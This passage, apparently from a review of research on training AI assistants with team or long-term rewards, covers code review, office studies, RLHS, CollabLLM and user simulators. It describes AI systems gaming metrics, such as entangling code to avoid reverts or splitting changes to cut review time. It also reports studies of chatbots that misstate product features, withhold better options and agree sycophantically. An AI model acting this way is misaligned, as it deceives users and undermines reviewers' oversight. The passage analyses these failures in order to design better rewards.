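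Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, which misses cases where a maintainer rewrites bad code instead of reverting it. A model trained to avoid reverts could exploit this by making changes so entangled with other code that they are easier to rewrite than to undo. It could also stick to parts of the project that nobody looks at. And a revert doesn't always mean the code was faulty. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that maintainers also undo changes when they redesign something.

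Rewarding code for how long it lasts would not avoid these problems. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code after merging and made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 comparisons showed people modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. A reward based on survival could therefore credit a model for the project it worked on instead of the code it wrote.

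Review time is the closest measure of the extra work for reviewers, but GitHub records elapsed time, not time spent reviewing. A pull request may wait a day for a five-minute review. Pansuriya and colleagues could explain only 12% of the variation in time to merge from what was known at submission, including the size of the change. Much of the rest probably reflects queues and reviewers' availability. A model trained to reduce review time per change could split one change into ten, even if total review time rose, or write explanations so reassuring that maintainers stop checking.

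A better reward would combine these measures and charge for rejected submissions too. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers had rejected 46% of the agents' fixes, and even fixes for irrelevant tasks had drawn a median of three comments first. A simple version would be:

```
expected reward = (chance of merging × value if merged) − cost of review
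```

Suppose a merged change is worth 60 minutes of maintainers' time and reviewing it takes 20 minutes whether or not it is merged. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of merging is above one third. If review time isn't counted, any chance above zero is enough, which was the problem with cURL's bounty. The value has to reflect how much the change matters and whether it holds up later, or the model will go back to easy documentation fixes. At cURL's recent confirmation rate of about 15%, a confirmed vulnerability would have to be worth the time of nearly seven reviews, ignoring the ordinary bugs that reports also uncover. A serious vulnerability probably is, but a minor one may not be.

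## Office teams: what studies of shared work find

Most office work leaves no public record of who checked or corrected what, so researchers study it through interviews, surveys, software logs and experiments. Many are in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a field that has examined how groups use software since the 1980s. A classic argument in CSCW is that getting work done depends on people coordinating and fixing problems together, not only on each person's productivity. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) applies this argument to AI. An assistant can make a first draft faster to write while adding to the time people spend checking it.

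### Who does the extra work

In 1988 the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin tried to explain why companies kept investing in software for groups despite poor results. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, he argued that such software often requires extra work from people who get no benefit from it. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, was meant to help the manager who called the meeting, but it could find a free slot only if everyone kept an electronic calendar up to date. Many of the staff who had no other use for the calendar didn't bother, so the scheduler failed for the manager too. Recorded voice messages had a similar flaw, because they were quicker for the sender than typing but took the recipient longer than reading.

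Grudin also explained why companies kept repeating the mistake. The managers who chose which products to build trusted their intuition, and they often stood to benefit from those products themselves. Group software is also hard to evaluate because its effects depend on many people and take weeks to appear, whereas one person can try out a word processor in an afternoon.

An assistant trained on one user's ratings fits this description well. The user gets a report in minutes and rates it, but the colleagues who have to check the report don't influence the reward. Unlike the scheduler, which needed everybody's cooperation, an assistant needs only its user's. Staff could make the scheduler fail by neglecting their calendars, and its developer would eventually notice. But a colleague can't easily refuse a poor report from a manager, and may never mention how long it took to fix. So an assistant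 could stay popular with users for years while creating work for other people.

For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. They want designers to consider the people who receive AI-supported work as much as those who produce it. They cite earlier research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their colleagues' trust and seemed less competent. Senders therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, even though recipients need to know about it to decide how carefully to check the work.

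### Why AI use stayed private

Two interview studies led by Qing Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University looked at whether AI had become part of how teams work together. In the first, *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 members of a remote software organisation in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and ten of them again two years later.

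The people interviewed in 2023 had two main complaints. They often found out too late that someone had stopped contributing (one developer had done nothing for an entire work cycle), and messages and responsibilities got lost between people who rarely met. They hoped AI would detect a missed milestone or an unusual silence and quietly alert the team.

By 2025 they were using AI daily, but for writing their own code and documents. Both problems remained. The organisation had tried using AI to match people to teams and concluded that it couldn't handle the "people dynamic". Automatic note-takers were convenient, but people still used email and chat to sort out misunderstandings.

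AI had nevertheless changed what colleagues expected of one another. One engineer said that a feature that used to take a day now took about four hours, and that managers and teammates had come to expect more. A product manager could now build a rough interface without waiting for an engineer. People accepted a colleague's use of AI as long as the colleague was open about it and could explain the result.

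The participants were a small group of AI enthusiasts in one organisation, reporting their own experience. The researchers also asked different questions in each round, first what people imagined AI might do and later what it was doing. This made some disappointment likely, although they reminded people of their earlier answers to make the comparison fairer.

One interviewee, a technical architect, guessed in 2023 that about a dozen measures might capture teamwork, and that a model could learn from past projects which teams would succeed. By 2025 the architect thought there was "no concrete reality you could put into a database" to define good teamwork, because somebody always has to make an arbitrary judgement. This goes too far if the aim is only to reward an AI assistant for particular team results, since a company can record whether a project shipped or how long a review took. But it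 is a good reason not to treat any such record as a measure of teamwork in general. Another interviewee pointed to a risk in collecting these records, worrying in 2023 that someone might lose their job over a misread signal.

In *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 journalists, editors and managers at Chinese news organisations. All had used AI at work or helped plan its use. Journalists commonly drafted and summarised with public chatbots such as DeepSeek, but few knew what their colleagues were doing. One editor described wondering whether a draft contained AI text and having to check it as if it did, which adds work even when the journalist wrote every word.

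The reasons the newsrooms gave for not sharing their use of AI had little to do with the quality of its answers:

- **Blame.** When AI use is private, a manager knows whom to hold responsible for an error. One senior manager feared that under an official policy, a journalist could reply that they had only followed it.
- **Priorities.** Newsrooms put their small technical teams to work on in-house AI systems, largely to meet government expectations, and had written no guidance on using AI together.
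- **Product design.** Chatbots are built for one user. An editor sees the pasted text but not the prompts, the rejected versions or the model's misunderstandings.
- **Shame.** One journalist compared using AI to cheating in an exam. Another expected an old-fashioned editor to take it as a lack of seriousness.
- **Readers.** Social media users had begun hunting for AI-written news, so admitting to any use could damage a newspaper's reputation.

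Changing the reward would not affect most of this list. A newsroom has to decide who answers for mistakes, and a chatbot company can add a shared history without retraining the model. A new reward could help more with the editor's checking, because an assistant trained to save editors' time might mark which claims it had not verified, as in the shorter draft from the earlier example. But a journalist who is hiding the use of AI would probably delete those marks before sending the text.

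### Microsoft 365 Copilot: less email, the same meetings

A field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best source on how much time AI saves or adds, which interviews can't show. This Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to a random half of its participants for six months. The researchers compared the two groups using software logs, which recorded what people did and for how long, but not what they wrote.

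| Weekly measure | Average before | Change with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Working time in blocks free of email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

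The third column averages over everyone who received Copilot, including the roughly 10% who never opened it. The last column estimates the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks. It probably overstates that effect, because the calculation attributes any time that occasional users saved to regular users. In a later version of the abstract, Dillon and colleagues report a smaller figure. The 80% of recipients who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment.

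People used Copilot most in meetings, yet their time in meetings didn't fall. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes agreement from everyone in it. The typical worker in the study had only one close colleague with Copilot, so few teams had a reason to agree on anything new. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests another explanation, that better notes and summaries make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. If so, the mix of meetings should have changed, but Dillon and colleagues found little sign of that.

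The researchers tested whether more shared access made a difference by splitting the workers into two halves according to how many of their close colleagues had Copilot. They found no significant differences between the halves. This is weak evidence that shared access doesn't matter, because even in the half with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

One result suggests that a group can benefit from a tool each member uses alone. Documents that a worker wrote mainly alone took as long as before. But when at least one colleague also contributed, people with access to AI finished documents about 42 hours sooner, down from an average of 288 hours. For regular users, the estimated reduction was 73 hours, or about 25%. These figures measure elapsed time, not hours of work. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may find AI more useful for keeping up with colleagues'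 edits than for drafting.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether Copilot's users took up more of other people's time. The users replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring colleagues. But nobody measured whether their emails became longer or vaguer. A saving of 1.3 hours spread over 13.6 conversations is just under six minutes each. If each conversation had taken its other participants six more minutes in total, the group would have saved no time, and the comparison would not have detected this because most of those people were outside the study. Nothing suggests that this happened. Still, three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and a measure of recipients' time would have made the result more convincing.

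### How much does workslop cost?

In the workslop survey mentioned earlier, BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked recipients how much time they lost. They ran the survey online in August and September 2025.

Respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of it came from peers, and 18% went from staff to managers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The monthly and yearly figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of workers who had received workslop in the past month. Applied to all 10,000 employees, it would total about $22 million a year.

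All these numbers depend on people's memories and guesses. Few office workers record how long they spend puzzling over a bad memo, and they can easily overestimate the time an irritating one took. Respondents also had to judge both whether the work was poor and whether AI had produced it, so they probably counted some bad human writing as workslop. BetterUp also has an interest in the results, because the web page that gives the costs promotes the company's platform as a way to improve how staff use AI.

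There is other evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Software developers in *From Gains to Strains* (2025) had the same complaint, and one reported spending far more time than before editing and fact-checking colleagues' writing. The open-source code reviewers in the previous section had a similar burden.

Choudhuri and colleagues cite survey figures in which 38% of US desk workers had received workslop and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month on it. Averaged over all workers, including those who received none, that is about 18 minutes a week. In the Copilot experiment, people with access to the tool saved about 78 minutes a week on email alone. On this rough comparison, the time saved would easily exceed the time lost if everyone had such a tool, and the two would roughly cancel out if only about one worker in four had one.

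This compares logged time with remembered time, for different people using different tools, so it can't settle whether AI saves office teams time overall. It does show that workslop can be common and annoying without making the average team worse off. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A worker who receives a lot of workslop and has no assistant is worse off even if the average team is not, and an approval reward never counts that worker's experience.

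### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best evidence that ordinary assistants can help teams comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues) describes the experiment and appeared as a working paper in 2025, with the final version in *Organization Science* in 2026. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day in a virtual workshop, developing a new idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The best proposals went to the unit's leaders.

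The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and those who used it had an hour's training in prompting it. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top 10% | Rise in positive emotions, compared with working alone without AI |
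|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% | – |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| Alone with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

The quality and emotion figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those from people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it.

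The experiment gives strong evidence that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes, but only suggestive evidence that it improves an existing team. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but the evidence for that gap is weak (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI also had the largest share of top proposals, which was clearly higher than the share for people working alone without AI, but not clearly higher than the share for pairs without AI (p = 0.19).

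Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a technical or a commercial proposal, perhaps because the more influential partner got their way. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two. Employees who rarely worked on new products also benefited from AI. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone who regularly did such work.

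Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Those with AI reported larger rises in excitement, energy and enthusiasm, and their anxiety, frustration and distress fell relative to those of people working alone without it. Some of this may be due to the novelty of the day's work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* also cautions that less friction isn't always good for a team, because disagreement can lead to better ideas.

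The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for one day, so the results may not carry over to teams with habits, grudges and shared deadlines. Four of the eleven authors worked at Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, and another author had been a paid consultant to the company. But random assignment and judges who didn't know the conditions make it hard for these ties to have produced the main result.

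### How an assistant can help a team without training on team outcomes

Nobody had trained this chatbot on team outcomes. OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4, and the researchers say the tool was not optimised for collaborative work. Training on individual people's judgments is therefore compatible with better results for a group.

This is less surprising if a reply's effect on a team is split into two parts:

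```
effect on the team = effect on the user + effect on everyone else
```

A user's approval is an imperfect measure of how much a reply helps that user. At Procter & Gamble, both members of a pair used the assistant, sharing one screen and one goal, so a better idea helped both of them and there was almost nobody else in the team to harm. Some of the benefit may also have had little to do with any reward. The model could give a commercial specialist technical suggestions because it had learned about technical subjects, mostly in the first stage of training. Even when a reply harms colleagues, the team still benefits overall if the user gains more than the colleagues lose.

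The experiment therefore counts against the strong claim that assistants trained for individuals are generally bad for teams. It compared AI with no AI, not two assistants with different training, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a team-based reward. Such a reward would change an assistant's behaviour only where it ranks replies differently from single-user approval, as it did with the two drafts of the report. These cases should be rare when the people who use the AI also finish the work, and more common when they hand the work to someone else.

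The proposals illustrate the handover. Pairs without AI wrote about 410 words on average, while pairs with AI wrote about 925. Among proposals written without AI, longer ones didn't score higher, so the judges probably weren't just rewarding length. But the judges had no time limit, and the quality score doesn't account for reading time. At 250 words a minute, the longer proposals take each reader about two extra minutes. That is little extra time for a better product idea, but it would matter more in a memo to 200 people, or if readers had to check every added claim.

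The clearest room for improvement was in how pairs chose among their ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas before choosing one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time (picking at random would give 20%). The AI groups still ended up with better ideas, because all five tended to be better. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's tendency to agree with people may have weakened their judgement. One would expect an approval reward to encourage such agreement. The researchers can't confirm their explanation, since participants may not have used the chatbot to choose. It also fits poorly with the finding that people with AI were less confident than others that their proposal would rank in the top 10%.

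If agreement was the cause, training on a team outcome could work better here than training on approval, even though everyone affected is a user. A pair might well give a thumbs-down to a reply saying that their favourite idea was the weakest of the five, but training on the judges' scores would favour that reply if it was true and the pair acted on it.

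## Scoring an answer by what follows it: RLHS and CollabLLM

At Procter & Gamble, the judges scored finished proposals rather than the chatbot's replies. Two training methods apply a similar idea to assistants that serve one person. In RLHS, raters score the advice only after seeing what happened when the user acted on it. CollabLLM scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out. Both methods take into account later effects than ordinary RLHF does, but only effects on the user.

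Both methods use language models to simulate what happens after an answer, because waiting for real consequences would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Their results therefore depend heavily on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

### Why a rater who has to predict can be misled

Advice is often useful only once someone acts on it. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat doesn't yet know whether the product will do the job, so the rating is partly a forecast, based mostly on information from the assistant. The assistant can raise its score by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic.

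*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value a conversation with an assistant. Foresight value is the benefit the user should expect, given what the rater believes after the conversation. Hindsight value is the benefit according to a model of the world that the conversation cannot influence. Ordinary ratings track foresight value, while reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) aims at hindsight value.

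In RLHS, a simulated user reads the assistant's advice and makes a decision, such as what to buy. A language model acting as the world model then simulates the result, which the rater sees before judging the assistant. Lying tends to lower the score because a false claim can persuade the user to buy a product but can't make the product work. The rater also remembers the conversation, so they could still favor the more charming assistant when two outcomes are equally good.

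This is one way to carry out what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update, which was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much of the future the rater has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. It makes these assumptions:

- The user's benefit at each step lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1.
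- The rater compares two outcomes, A and B, and chooses between them as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- The rater sees what happens for N steps after the conversation.

Let D be A's lead over B in total benefit to the user over an unlimited future, and let k measure how reliably the rater picks the better outcome. Then the chance that the rater prefers A lies between two values:

```
lower limit = σ(k × (D − E))        upper limit = σ(k × (D + E))

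E = γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum benefit per step) / (1 − γ)
σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)
```

E is the most that the unseen future could add or subtract. If γ is 0.9 and the benefit per step runs from 0 to 1, E is 9 when the rater sees no consequences, 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. If the rater sees enough steps, their choices become almost as informative as those of someone who saw every consequence.

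The theorem limits the error from stopping too early, but not the error from simulating the future wrongly. For the second error, Liang and colleagues argue separately that a world model's mistakes give the assistant no reason to lie if they don't depend on what the assistant said. This is right, but such mistakes can still reward bad advice.

### The television that might not play 3D films

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. The chatbot's information confirms that option A ($1,807) and option B ($1,475) can play them but doesn't specify whether option C ($953) can. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could, and the customer chose C. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that C's 3D capability was not specified and recommended B.

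Liang and colleagues score the customer's real benefit, which they call true utility, as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If C can't play 3D films, buying it scores −1, buying B scores 1 and buying A scores 0.82. If C can, buying it scores 1 and buying B scores 0.65, because a cheaper suitable television was available. On these figures, C is the better choice only if there is at least an 85% chance that it plays 3D films.

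An immediate rating doesn't reflect this calculation, because the customer leaves happy to have found a bargain. A hindsight rating does, but only if the simulated outcomes are realistic. If unlisted features were nearly always present in the world model's simulations, training would again favour the chatbot that recommended C.

### Training and results

Liang and colleagues tested shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, the chatbot had a table of three options with their prices and eight other features, and the customer had to ask the chatbot for this information. The language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model.

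For each training comparison, the simulated customer talked to chatbots at two rival stores and decided what, if anything, to buy from each. The customer then learned the results and said which store had given better service. In the baseline version, the customer judged the service before learning the results. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each version and used them to train two smaller Llama models. They tried both PPO, which trains against a reward model as in standard RLHF, and DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons.

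They also varied whether the customer found out only about the item bought (partial hindsight) or got the full information (oracle hindsight). The table gives results for the shopping chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with customers' ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
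| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers very satisfied, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings brought the ratings much closer to the real benefit, which became positive but small. Most of the improvement remained when the small model ran the simulations, although they were less accurate than the large model's. This supports the argument that a flawed world model can still remove much of the incentive to lie.

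Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B shopping chatbot with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, chose whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
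|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. The same people changed their minds about the same service once they knew more, which is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot.

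The purchases were imaginary, though, and the researchers told buyers immediately whether they had chosen well. Real customers may take months to discover a missing feature, or never look for it. The chatbots also gave answers prepared in advance, so the study did not test open conversation.

With partial hindsight, a chatbot can still score well by withholding facts that the user never discovers. In the paper's example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, found that it met the requirement and had no way of knowing that B would have saved $180. Users often don't discover the time their colleagues lose, either.

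### CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for the conversation it leads to

RLHS deals with advice that sounds better than it is, while CollabLLM deals with assistants that answer too soon. When a request is vague, an answer that looks complete usually gets a better immediate score than a clarifying question, even when the question would save several rounds of correction.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by the average result of the conversations that could follow it. They call this the multiturn-aware reward:

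```
MR(m | h, g) = average over possible futures f of R(h + m + f | g)

R = S(final answer, reference answer) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J
```

Here m is the reply being scored, h is the conversation so far and g is the user's goal. Each future f is a possible continuation after the reply. R scores the whole conversation and has three parts:

- **S, task success.** The training program takes the final answer from the conversation and compares it with a known good answer, for example by running tests on code.
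- **The length penalty.** Tokens are the word fragments that the user has to read and write. λ sets the price of each one, and the penalty stops growing at 1.
- **J, interactivity.** A language model rates how engaging and responsive the assistant is, from 0 to 1.

For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so 200 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. Suppose a clarifying question adds 200 tokens and raises the chance of a correct final answer from 40% to 70%. If J stays the same, asking raises the expected reward by 0.2. The question would earn nothing for task success if it were scored on its own, because it contains no answer.

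To estimate the average, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue each conversation three times, for up to two more turns. They gave it the user's goal and instructed it to make vague requests at first, show gaps in its knowledge and make occasional mistakes. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the replies with higher average rewards.

In one coding example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Its final code was wrong. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences and ended with code that passed every test. A language model that judged only the immediate replies rated the original model's code as more helpful, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for CollabLLM's question.

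### What CollabLLM achieved

The three tasks were writing a document, solving a programming problem and solving a difficult math problem. The main baseline was the same Llama model instructed to ask questions and be proactive. The table shows results for the version of CollabLLM trained with online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new conversations during training.

| Task | Measure | Instructed model | CollabLLM | Relative gain |
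|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Similarity to a target article (BLEU score) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5.1% |
| Programming | Solutions that pass the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |

The last column averages 18.5%, the paper's headline gain in task performance. The absolute gains are modest, about two to four points, and the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but training had rewarded the model for interactivity, so this is weaker evidence of a benefit to users.

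Wu and colleagues also tested whether looking ahead caused the improvement. On the document task, they trained one version with the same kinds of reward but no simulated future, and others that looked one, two or three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally gave better documents and shorter conversations. This comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead, which most studies of team or long-term rewards don't do.

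The researchers then asked 201 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People were also 15.6% faster with it than with the model that had only been told to ask questions, which they found repetitive. One person who used the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

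These results suggest that a reward based on later turns can help real users even when training used only simulated ones. But participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the time saved may differ for people who can stop when they like. The writers also rated their own documents, and nobody asked whether a reader found the blog post clear or an admissions officer found the personal statement convincing.

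### Do simulated users prepare an assistant for real ones?

A language model asked to play a user tends to behave like an assistant. In a study of search conversations, *AutoSim* (2026) measured 37.5 words per message from a simulated user, compared with 12.8 from real people. The simulated messages were also more polite and complete.

Simulated users make an assistant's job too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on a set of customer-service tasks with real and simulated users. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4–84.4% of those played by leading commercial models. An assistant trained with simulated users may never learn to cope with someone who gives half an answer or changes the requirements.

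In the most direct test, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model that role-played a user, with instructions adapted from CollabLLM's. To make other versions more realistic, the researchers started from real opening messages and then added varied personalities. For the last simulator, they fine-tuned a model on users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, so that it learned to write like real users.

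The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, and in a study with 283 people. The study included only two of the trained assistants.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| The same, with varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
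| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with people, training against the simple role-player produced no measurable improvement. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator beat the original assistant, and people chose it over the one trained against the role-player 57.3% of the time.

When tested with role-played users, the assistant trained with the simple role-player scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With users played by a fine-tuned simulator, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. Much of what the first assistant had learned worked only on users like those it had trained with. Using a larger and newer model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did.

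The two studies differed in their rewards as well as in the size of the assistant, which may explain why this result seems to contradict CollabLLM's results with people. CollabLLM's reward included a comparison with a known good answer, while the reward in Suh and colleagues' experiment came entirely from language models that judged the finished conversation. A simulated user who steers the conversation somewhere unrealistic may do more damage when the reward has no outside check.

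An experiment by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues supports this explanation (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, October 2026). They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and trained an assistant to ask for them. An ordinary language model played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description. In tests with simulated users, this share rose from 28% to 78%.

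Then 76 people tried to recreate pictures with the assistant's help, in 456 sessions. The trained assistant got significantly closer to the target picture than the original assistant did, with fewer questions and in less time. The simulated users didn't have to be very realistic, probably because they only had to supply facts and their opinions didn't affect the reward. Participants could look at the target picture, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which users of real assistants often don't.

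RLHS falls between these cases. Its simulated customers gave opinions, but only after learning a fact about the product. Liang and colleagues compared them with people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people in each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time and made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. These results are reassuring for simple purchases with one stated requirement, but they are little evidence that a model could predict how someone will feel about a career decision a year later.

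### Better simulators and better tests of them

One remedy is to train more realistic simulators. Phan and colleagues trained one on real conversations in which people had also explained their thoughts. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes another improved simulator, UserLM-2.0, which still trailed real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness.

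A simulator can also become less realistic as training proceeds, because the assistant starts to behave in ways the simulator has not encountered. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or retraining the simulator on fresh conversations with people. Short simulations keep errors from building up, but they can end before the benefit of a good early question appears.

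It is hard to tell whether a simulator is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, such as forgetting requirements or favouring one agent, and tested whether the evaluation methods of four earlier studies could detect them. None detected more than six, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work. The paper's own measures detected all ten, but none of the six simulators it compared was best at every level.

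A simulated user that accepts broken work is especially damaging to methods like RLHS and CollabLLM. If it approves anything that looks finished, simulating further ahead only adds more misplaced approval to the reward.

### COSHOP: when the user doesn't yet know what to want

The simulated users in RLHS and CollabLLM have a clear goal from the start, even if they don't reveal it at once. But real users may have to learn what matters. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that tread depth affects where they can walk safely, so they couldn't answer a question about it.

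COSHOP, a benchmark from June 2026, tests how well agents help such users (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026, *Beyond expert users*). Each simulated user is looking for a particular piece of clothing, film or book, based on something a real person bought or rated highly. The user starts with only a few preferences. The agent can bring out some others, such as price, by asking a question. The user forms preferences about certain other features only after seeing examples, and about the rest only after a technical explanation.

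The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then chooses one based only on the preferences they have formed so far. The benchmark records whether the right item was among the five and whether the user chose it. Saracay and colleagues call the second measure team accuracy, although the team is one user and an AI agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but team accuracy was only 27.6% when it had to work with the user. Most of this loss came before the user made a choice. Across the three kinds of product, the agent's five recommendations included the right item only about 32% of the time, because the conversation hadn't brought out enough of what the user would want. The remaining drop, from about 32% to 27.6%, came from users who didn't pick the right item when it was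 recommended.

The loss at the last step was sometimes larger. With GPT-5.2, the right item of clothing was on the list 65% of the time, but users chose it only 56% of the time. Some of the agents' reports left out or misdescribed important features. In other cases, the user still didn't know enough to tell similar items apart. When Saracay and colleagues gave users complete descriptions and a full set of preferences, the users improved on the agent's ranking, picking the right item more often than the agent had ranked it first.

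None of the five models tested gave technical explanations without being asked. Replacing the item descriptions that agents gave during the conversation with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's team accuracy from 36% to 46%. Letting agents see users' past ratings hardly helped.

In a small check with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This supports the idea that people need information before they can state some preferences, but COSHOP's main results come from simulated users who form a lasting preference after a single example or explanation. The benchmark also counts only one item as right, so a user's happy choice of an equally good alternative would count as a failure.

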